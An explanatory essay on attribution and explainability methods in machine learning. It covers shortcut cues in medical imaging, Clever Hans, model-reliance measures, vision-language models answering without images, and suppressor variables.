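# Explainability as a complement to accuracy: what attribution methods can and cannot tell us about model reliance

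## Accuracy, reliance and attribution: the basic terms

Explainability in machine learning is the study of why a model gives the outputs it does. Attribution methods, one family of explainability tools, divide the credit for a prediction among parts of the input, such as the regions of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Auditors use them alongside accuracy, the usual measure of performance, because accuracy measures how often a model is correct but not what evidence it used. Knowing what evidence a model used matters most where mistakes are serious and the evidence is hard to see, so much of the literature comes from medicine.

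### A model and its test score

Suppose a group of hospitals wants software that flags pneumonia. For each patient, the software takes a chest X-ray and a short clinical note ("fever and cough for three days") and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means pneumonia is likely. Every X-ray has a small marker burned into the corner of the image, and the marker differs between hospitals.

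A trained model of this kind is a function, a fixed rule that turns an input into a score. The rule contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the model on examples labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. Nobody specifies which parts of the image should count. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network with 6,963,081 parameters for this diagnosis, and no one can tell from a list of that many numbers which features of the image the network uses.

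A model that large could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some examples back. Zech and colleagues assigned 70 per cent of the patients at two of their three hospital systems to training, 10 per cent to tuning the settings of the training process, and 20 per cent to testing. They divided the data by patient so that X-rays of the same person could not appear in both training and testing.

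Accuracy is the share of these held-out test examples for which the model's answer agrees with the label. A score above a cut-off, say 0.5, counts as "pneumonia". If the model agrees with the label for 920 of 1,000 test patients, its accuracy is 92 per cent. For the same two hospital systems, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. Medical papers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Both figures come from comparing scores with labels, and two models with the same figure can use different evidence.

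### Features and modalities

A feature is one part of an input that an auditor can credit separately. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, uses the word in its digital health glossary for a model's input variables. In a table of patient records, each column is a feature. Features are harder to define in images. An X-ray at the 224 by 224 resolution Zech and colleagues used has 50,176 pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. An auditor can group the pixels into square patches or draw named regions, such as the left lung, the heart and the marker. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, counts both raw pixels and higher-level attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, as features. The choice of features limits what an audit can find. If one patch covers both the marker and the top of a shoulder, an auditor cannot use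 that patch's score to separate their contributions.

A modality is a whole channel of input, such as image, text or audio. The pneumonia model has two, the X-ray and the note. Other combinations are common in medicine. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), for example, deals with predictions from tabular records and biomarkers. The hospital marker belongs to the image modality even if it consists of letters, because the model receives it as pixels. Finding that the model depends mostly on the image therefore does not show whether it depends on the lungs or on the marker in the corner.

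### Shortcuts and the horse that could count

The lettering on X-rays is a concern because it can reveal which hospital took the image, and pneumonia rates can differ widely between hospitals. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were labelled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Technicians had placed a metal token on the patient that showed in the corner of the image, and its appearance often varied with the site. Anyone who could tell the hospitals apart by the token could make a fair guess at the diagnosis without looking at the lungs. Mount Sinai's emergency department also stored its portable X-rays in inverted colours, with distinctive text about the side of the body and the type of scanner, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand. *RoentMod*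 (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) still lists such markers among the well-established sources of trouble in medical imaging.

The marker is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the evidence the task ought to test. *Navigating Shortcuts* uses the term more narrowly. It defines a spurious correlation as an irrelevant feature occurring together with the label, and uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Applying "shortcut" to the cue itself is more convenient for an audit, because the marker can then be called a shortcut before we know whether a particular model relies on it.

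The classic case is a horse named Hans, whom Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped his hoof to answer sums, spelling questions and calendar problems, even for strangers when von Osten was away. A commission looked for deliberate tricks that September and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then spent October and November varying the conditions. In *Clever Hans* (1911), Pfungst describes showing the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98 per cent of trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8 per cent when nobody present did. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so a tired or uncooperative horse could not explain the gap. He also fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not. He was responding to slight movements of the questioner's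 head. Questioners unintentionally bent forward a little after asking, which set him tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the expected tap, which stopped him. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

Months of correct answers had not shown whether Hans could add or was watching people's heads. At an ordinary exhibition the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so either method would have produced the same taps. Pfungst settled the question by intervention, which in an audit means deliberately changing the input to see whether the output changes. His blinders established only that Hans needed to see something. To find out what, Pfungst had to watch the questioners closely and then make the movement himself. Someone auditing the pneumonia model likewise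 has to establish that the image matters, and then which part of it matters. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the horse's name, "Clever Hans", for predictors that are right for the wrong reason.

Reliance is the degree to which a model's output depends on a given feature or modality. The auditor has to specify what "depends" means, because different measures of it can give different results. It could mean how far one patient's score moves when somebody paints over the marker, how far it moves when somebody pastes in another hospital's marker, or how much accuracy over the whole test set drops when the markers are removed.

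A driver is narrower in scope, since it is the feature or modality that produced one particular prediction. A model might rely heavily on the marker across thousands of patients, yet give one patient a high score because of a large white area in the right lung. The white area is then the driver of that prediction.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is a set of scores that divides the credit for a prediction among features or modalities. The scores are often measured against a baseline, a reference input that represents the features being absent. If the model returns 0.90 for a patient and 0.20 for the baseline, an attribution might divide the difference of 0.70 by giving 0.45 to the marker, 0.15 to the lower right lung and 0.10 to the word "fever". There are several competing ways to choose the baseline and compute the shares. For images, the usual display is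 a heatmap, in which colour marks the pixels with the largest scores.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, prefer to call heatmaps "claims" about which parts of the input are more relevant than others. This is safer than thinking of attribution scores as measurements, since a claim can be false. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model uses, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what a person expects the model to use.

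Suppose the model's prediction really does depend on the marker. A heatmap that highlights the marker is then faithful, even though a radiologist will find it bizarre. If the heatmap instead highlights a cloudy area in the lung, it will look excellent to the radiologist but be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation provided with it, and takes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

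Asking radiologists to grade heatmaps measures plausibility, and so does measuring how much the heatmaps overlap with diseased areas that radiologists have outlined. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, likewise classifies a benchmark as a test of plausibility because its annotators highlight the words that could justify their decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human grading to judge whether an explanation matches the model, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

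They are equally wary of testing explanations by whether people perform better with them. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is correct and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

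A developer can print out every parameter and intermediate number in a model, but there is no agreed way of getting from them to a statement such as "it used the marker". Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers have no standard definition of a model's reasoning process, or of what it would mean for two such processes to match. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular task or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful outright.

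### Three questions for an auditor

Someone auditing the pneumonia model may want to know whether it is right, what information it uses, and whether it should use that information. Attribution is relevant only to the second question.

The test set and its labels are used to check whether the model is right. What the model uses to make a prediction is a separate question, which applies to wrong predictions as much as to correct ones. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human-provided labels kept out of any evaluation of faithfulness, because labels reflect people's ideas of what the model should do, and the evaluation then moves towards measuring plausibility. A heatmap that gives all the credit to the marker may be a good attribution even though the model is bad.

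Whether the model should use a feature depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts* illustrates this with photographs of birds. The water in the background is irrelevant if the task is to recognise waterbirds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to sort the birds by habitat, the model should use the water rather than the bird's shape.

The answer is easy for the hospital marker but less clear for other cues in an X-ray. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so tubes often appear in X-rays with that label, and a model may learn to find the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Such a model could miss new patients in an emergency department who need a tube but don't have one yet. The tube would be quite good evidence if the task were to count last year's treated cases in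 an archive. An attribution that gave the tube most of the credit could be equally faithful in both settings.

The portable scanner is a harder case because the type of scanner indicates how ill a patient is. At Mount Sinai, most of the portable X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues warn that a model using such cues may perform well even at new hospitals and still be of limited clinical use. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, defines them as task-irrelevant signals that are "unstable under distribution shift", meaning that they stop working when the data change. A cue that reflects medical practice everywhere could remain stable and so fall outside this definition. Someone who knows what the diagnosis is for would still have to decide whether the model may use it.

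## What a high accuracy score leaves undecided

The simplest case of two models with the same accuracy and different reliance needs only two features.

### Two copies of the label

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients, half of them ill (label 1) and half healthy (label 0). Each patient's record has two features, both exact copies of the label. Model A returns the first feature and ignores the second, while Model B does the reverse, so both score 100 per cent.

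An auditor can tell Model A and Model B apart by shuffling the first feature, which means randomly reassigning its 1,000 values among the patients while leaving the second feature and the labels unchanged. Half the values are 1s and half are 0s, so each patient has an even chance of receiving one that matches the label. Model A's accuracy drops to about 50 per cent, while Model B's stays at 100 per cent because the feature it uses has not changed.

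A model can also fall in between. Model C returns 1 only if both features are 1, and it also scores 100 per cent on the original records. After the shuffle it still gets every healthy patient right, because the second feature is 0 for all of them, but it misses about half of the ill ones, so its accuracy drops to about 75 per cent.

Adding more patients of the same kind to the test set would not distinguish the three models. Their predictions differ only when the two features disagree, and the data contain no such patient. The shuffle creates those records artificially. Some attribution methods also have provable limits when features always vary together, so attribution will not necessarily distinguish the models either.

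### The range of reliance among good models

Exact copies are rare in real data, but overlapping features are common, and so are models that perform about equally well using different features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give analysts a way to measure this. They start from a loss, a number for how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so a model's average loss is its error rate.

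The analyst chooses a class of candidate models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every candidate whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model:

R(ε) = { f : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε }

If the reference model has an error rate of 8 per cent and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every candidate model with an error rate of up to 9 per cent. The set is named after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

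Fisher and colleagues then define the reliance of a single model f on a feature as a ratio:

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

The denominator is the model's ordinary expected loss. The numerator is its expected loss when each patient's value for the feature in question is replaced with that of another patient chosen at random, while the rest of the record and the label stay the same. The feature keeps its usual spread of values but no longer carries any information about the label. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature for its accuracy, and a ratio of 2 means that its loss doubles when the feature is scrambled. The ratio can also fall below 1. For example, a model that treats a sign of health as a sign of illness will do better once that feature is noise. Because the ratio compares losses, it requires labels, unlike some modality scores that do not use accuracy.

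The ratio is undefined for the three perfect models above because their ordinary loss is zero. It can be calculated if the two features still agree with each other for every patient but match the label for only 90 per cent of the ill and 90 per cent of the healthy. All three models then have an error rate of 10 per cent. Scrambling the first feature raises the error rate to 50 per cent for model A and 30 per cent for model C, and leaves model B's unchanged. Reliance on the first feature is therefore 5 for model A, 3 for model C and 1 for model B.

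Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest such ratio in the Rashomon set. If these three models are the only candidates, the range runs from 1 to 5. An auditor who knows only that a model is 90 per cent accurate cannot tell where it falls in that range. Accuracy can sometimes be enough to show whether a model depends on the feature. If the smallest ratio were 3, every model in the set would depend on it, and if the largest were 1, none would. Both conclusions hold only for the chosen class of models and the chosen ε.

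Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to fit models that predict its scores. They then computed how much such a model could rely on race and sex and still predict the scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. They gave procedures for computing this range of reliance for linear models and more flexible kernel models, but left neural networks as an open problem. For most of the systems discussed below, nobody can calculate the range, so an auditor has to examine the individual model.

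### The source tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes two image classifiers that had excellent test accuracy but relied on very different features. Both sorted photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images, into categories such as "horse", "car" and "train". One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image as a list of statistics, and the other was a deep neural network.

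The researchers computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The largest shares fell on the horse and its rider for the neural network, but on the lower left corner of the picture for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in that corner, a line of text showing where the picture came from, and the tag was distinctive of horse pictures. Nobody had noticed this, since people rarely look through a collection of that size image by image.

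The heatmaps alone could have misrepresented the model, so the researchers also altered the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The neural network had also learned a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of the others. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. They found it only when they used a program to group the heatmaps by similarity, and then confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the output. Attribution was a good source of suspicions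 in both cases, but in the second the heatmaps were of little use until the researchers analysed them systematically.

### Image questions without the images

The same problem arises in much larger systems with entire types of input. Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, and developers often report their accuracy on benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Pro versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3) on questions from six such benchmarks, without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with medical ones towards the top.

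These percentages look a little worse than they are, because guessing gets some answers right. On questions with five options, a model that scores 80 per cent with images would still score 20 per cent without them by choosing at random, which is a quarter of its original accuracy. The models kept far more than that.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The underlying language model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have already seen the answers. The trained model had evidently learned patterns in how the questions and options were written, so a top score on ReXVQA does not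 prove that a model can read an X-ray.

A model whose accuracy barely changes when the X-rays are removed may still have relied on them. When the question and the image both point to the answer, the model may use the image whenever there is one and fall back on the wording when there is not. Removing a modality shows how accurate the model can be without it, but doesn't establish how the model reached its answers when that modality was available.

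With that caution, comparisons between models of similar accuracy are informative. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. Three of their models had almost the same accuracy with the real images:

| Model | Real images | Blank images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
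| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

The sample is small, so the scores with real images are uncertain by roughly nine points either way. GPT-4o's large drop also came mostly from refusing to answer when given a blank image, so the drop partly measures caution.

How much a model's score depends on the images varies with the benchmark as well as the model. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from diagnostic questions published by two medical journals. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 29.6 points on the questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and by 1.0 point on those from *JAMA*, although its accuracy with images was similar on both (66.9 and 69.9 per cent). The researchers also identified 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered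 without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent on these with the images and 37.7 per cent without them, where random guessing would give 20 per cent. Either the clinicians had overlooked clues in the wording and the options, or the model had seen some of the questions during training, which Gu and colleagues could not rule out because the questions are public.

In *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* (2026), Buckley and colleagues varied the text that accompanied medical images and found that accuracy rose with the amount of informative text.

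A model that receives no images sometimes scores higher than models that do. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received only the question scored 55.3 per cent, ahead of two multimodal systems, LLaVA-Med-7B at 47.9 per cent and another at 46.6 per cent. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image. Always answering "yes" would score 100 per cent on one part of the test set, where the finding asked about was always present.

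### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these studies now have successors, and the more recent evidence is mixed. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of open models, including versions of Qwen3.5, on six sets of medical image questions. Average accuracy was 62.6 per cent with the full input, 54.0 per cent without the image, and 29.7 per cent with only the answer options.

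Images made more difference in other recent tests. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of real online medical consultations in China, reports that patients' images raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images substantially reduced the accuracy of five models, but the models kept about three quarters of it. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, fell from 72.0 to 54.9 per cent.

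The clearest evidence that current models use the image comes from pictures that contradict expectations. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used images such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. For each model, the study kept only the items on which the model gave the expected answer from the text alone. In November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the answer shown in the image on 90 per cent of these items, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 92 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon on 95 per cent, excluding the roughly 10 per cent of replies that matched neither answer.

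When some of the pictures were cropped, the models still gave the image's answer in 83 to 91 per cent of cases if the crop kept the surprising object, compared with 30 to 51 per cent for a crop of the same size from elsewhere in the picture.

A model that ignored these pictures would have got almost every item wrong, so accuracy here does measure use of the image. It rarely does on ordinary benchmarks, because the expected answer is usually also the true one. The 90 to 95 per cent figure also applies only to everyday scenes with one odd object. It is good evidence that leading models do not generally disregard images, but a hospital cannot infer from it how the same models treat an X-ray with a suggestive clinical note.

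### Why training may not force a model to look

One might expect training to eliminate models that ignore the image, since they throw information away. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how strong the pressure against such models is. The standard training loss for vision-language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks.

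Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that uses both has an average loss equal to the uncertainty about A that remains when Q and V are known. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss equal to the uncertainty that remains when only Q is known. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information,

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

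where H stands for the remaining uncertainty. In words, the penalty for ignoring the image is exactly the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Some yes-or-no questions can always be answered correctly from the image. If the wording of such questions alone makes one answer 95 per cent likely, the best text-only model has an average loss of 0.29 bits per question, against 0 for the best model that uses the image. If the wording makes both answers equally likely, the text-only model's loss is 1 bit, which is the largest gap possible for a yes-or-no question. Fisher and colleagues use the term Rashomon set for the models whose loss is within ε of a reference model's. If the reference is the best model, the set includes a text-only model whenever the images add no more than ε bits of information about the answer beyond what the wording gives.

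A model that ignores the image cannot come close to the minimum loss when the image adds a lot. Even when the image adds only a little, a model must use it to reach the exact minimum. The abstract overstates this by counting the image-ignoring model among the optimal solutions of the standard loss, since the proof supports that only when the image adds nothing. However, training stops somewhere near the minimum, where a small penalty for ignoring the image may not be enough to matter.

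The proof also does not determine which of the near-best models training will produce. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that training favors reliance on text, because developers train the language part heavily before adding images, but this does not follow from the formula. In their data from ten domains, ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents and video frames, access to the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on the domain. A model that ignored images could do nearly as well as the others in the domain with the smallest gain but would fail badly in the one with the largest.

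### Whether better test sets would be enough

A better test set, one that included patients whose two features disagreed, would have separated models A, B and C by accuracy alone, without shuffling or attribution. Vankadaru and DuTell used surprising pictures as a test of this kind, and it worked.

Careful construction also helps with ordinary questions. The benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) has no sizable group of questions that models can answer from text alone, and accuracy on its easiest questions falls by 34 to 61 points without the image. In the chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, the text-only model did no better than chance once the researchers gave equal weight to its accuracy on patients with the finding and on patients without it. The questions were worded the same for both groups, so the text could not help.

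Repairing an existing benchmark is harder. Wang and colleagues looked for flaws in medical multiple-choice questions and found 306 in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Evening out the options lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. They then filtered and repaired 4,432 candidate questions and kept 1,000, on which accuracy without the image was only 5.2 per cent.

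That figure is well below the 20 per cent that random guessing gives on one of the three source collections, which suggests the filter favoured questions where the text misleads these particular models. With the full input, accuracy was 26.6 per cent. In a separate sample of 70 errors, 29 came mainly from faults in the questions or data. Wang and colleagues call the result "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free".

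A test designer can only break a shortcut they have thought of. Option length was an obvious candidate, because exam writers have warned about it for decades. Nobody had thought of the source tag on the horse pictures or the blue padding around the aeroplanes, and a new test set drawn from the same collection would have contained both.

Automatic filters have a similar weakness. A common way to find questions that do not need their image is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse under that instruction than when they left out the image but asked the same questions as though it were there. A filter that asks for explicit guesses will therefore miss questions that the model can answer without the image.

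Rewording the questions may also fix only part of the problem. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models give confident answers without an image in two ways. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a nonexistent picture and answers as if it had seen it, which better-written questions would not prevent. The evidence comes from the internal activations of two open models, and the paper presents the division as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test.

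Even a test that nobody can pass without the image would not rule out reliance on the hospital marker. The marker is in the image, so a model that reads it would do well as long as markers and diagnoses are correlated. To break that correlation, an auditor needs X-rays from hospitals with different markers, or edited X-rays, and somebody has to suspect the marker first. Attribution can raise that suspicion, as it did with the source tag, because the auditor does not have to name the cue in advance. But the cue has to fall within a feature that gets its own score, and somebody has to recognise it on the heatmap.

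### Four kinds of answer

A prediction can be right or wrong, and it can be based on the evidence the task is meant to test or on something else. For the pneumonia model, the four combinations are as follows.

| | Intended evidence | Unintended evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The patient has pneumonia, and the model responds to a cloudy area in the lung. | The patient has pneumonia, and the model responds to the marker of a hospital with many cases. |
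| **Wrong answer** | The patient is healthy, and the model mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for pneumonia. | The patient is healthy, and the model responds to the marker of a hospital with many cases. |

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, but not which evidence it used. Suppose two models are both right for 920 of 1,000 patients. The first used the lungs for 900 of those patients and the hospital's marker for 20, while the second used the lungs for 300 and the marker for 620. If the hospitals replaced their markers, 20 of the first model's correct answers would be at risk, compared with 620 of the second's.

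Real predictions often draw on both kinds of evidence, and it is difficult to separate their contributions even with a direct test. When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped an X-ray for one from a patient with the opposite label, the four systems that did use images kept about half of their previously correct answers. A system that keeps its answer may not have used the relevant part of the first X-ray, or it may have interpreted the first X-ray correctly and the second incorrectly.

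The distinction also affects how a developer should fix errors. A model that relies on the lungs but misclassifies a shadow may need more examples of harmless shadows. Those examples would do little for a model that relies on the marker. That model needs training data in which the marker no longer predicts the diagnosis.

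## Turning "what does the model rely on?" into a testable question

An auditor who asks whether the pneumonia model relies on the marker could mean at least four things by "relies on", and the answer can depend on which one they mean.

### Four meanings of reliance

In one sense, a model relies on a feature if a small change in that feature, with everything else held fixed, changes the output. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. Computing it requires no labels, and it describes the model only near one input.

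An auditor may instead ask whether scrambling the feature increases the model's error rate, as in the model reliance ratio of Fisher and colleagues. The answer describes performance over a whole test set.

Reliance can also mean that the feature moves the output away from a baseline. This is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the baseline is the average patient, a feature's share of the credit is

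share = weight × (patient's value − average value)

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula for linear models. If a patient's value for a feature equals the average, that feature gets no credit for that patient, however large its weight.

Finally, people often take "the model relies on this feature" to mean that the feature is associated with the label, so that knowing the feature helps in guessing the diagnosis. This is a fact about the data, so an auditor can check it from the patient records without running the model.

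A model can ignore a feature that is strongly associated with the label. Model B in the previous section never used the first feature, even though it was a perfect copy of the label. The reverse, where a model relies on a feature that is not strongly associated with the label, causes more trouble in practice.

### A feature that contains only noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a brain recording with two channels. The first picks up the brain signal of interest, s, plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, d. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

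x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best predictor subtracts x₂ from x₁, since x₁ − x₂ = s. It gives both channels weights of the same size, although x₂ contains none of the signal. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the label by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical version. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. Suppose that half the patients of each sex are ill. Illness adds 1 to the reading and health subtracts 1. Being male adds 1 and being female subtracts 1. The model takes the reading and subtracts the patient's recorded sex, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women.

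| Patient | Reading | Sex code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill man | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill woman | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy man | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy woman | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If a positive output means "ill", the model is always right. The reading alone would allow an accuracy of at most 75 per cent, because ill women and healthy men both have a reading of 0. Sex alone would give 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

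The four meanings give four different results for this model, and each invites its own mistake about sex.

| Meaning | Reading | Sex | Tempting but wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge: change in output per unit | +1 | −1 | Being male protects against the disease. |
| Scramble: error rate afterwards | 50% | 25% | Sex is a risk factor, though a weaker sign of the disease than the reading. |
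| Baseline: shares for an ill woman | 0 | +1 | Her blood test was irrelevant, and she is at risk because she is a woman. |
| Association: correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0 | The model does not use sex. |

The 25 per cent arises because scrambling gives half the patients the wrong sex code. With the wrong code, ill men and healthy women still end up on the correct side of zero, but ill women and healthy men do not.

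A suppressor can even get more weight than the feature whose noise it removes. In another example from Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other has almost none. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the correlation between output and label to 0.92.

Whether the output changes also depends on how the input changes. If the heart beats harder, the disturbance grows equally in both channels, so the difference between them stays the same and so does the output. If an auditor edits only the second channel in the file, the output changes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case and concludes that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

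Scrambling a feature can indicate reliance even when the model gives the same output for every real record. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which two features are exact copies of each other and the label is unrelated to either. The model subtracts one copy from the other, so it always outputs 0 on real data. Scrambling one copy creates records in which the two differ, so the output varies and the average squared error rises from 1 to 3. The increase comes entirely from off-distribution inputs, which are unlike any the model was trained on.

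### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues think it is, at least for most purposes people have in mind. They propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is associated with the label. A doctor who compares a model's important features with medical knowledge assumes that those features are associated with the label, and so does a scientist who looks among them for new signs of a disease. Both would be misled about sex in the example above. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, a 2025 paper, also treats importance given to unassociated features as an error, calling it a false positive in its title.

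Many popular methods fail the requirement. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived how a range of methods treat two features with correlated noise. Gradients, scrambling, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor some credit. The methods that gave it none accounted for how the features vary together in the data. One of them replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which is zero for sex in the example because the outputs for men and women are the same on average. Some neuroscientists now routinely make this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because the raw weights can be nonzero for sources that only help to cancel noise.

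Chen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that attributions can be true to the model or true to the data, and that an explanation of a particular model should credit the features it uses. They trained a model to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of attribution score, and set the features to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the scores that were true to the model, because the other scores gave some credit to features the model hardly used. They do not discuss suppressors in this argument, but a suppressor is a feature that the model uses. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) supports a similar view, since it ties importance to the predictive power a feature provides. By that measure sex is important, because it raises the best possible accuracy from 75 to 100 per cent.

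Read strictly, the association requirement also excludes features that are informative only in combination. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent coin tosses and a label that is 1 when the coins differ. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. The requirement would therefore give neither coin credit, leaving nothing to explain a perfect prediction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that judging features one at a time is not enough, and their alternative relies on a causal diagram.

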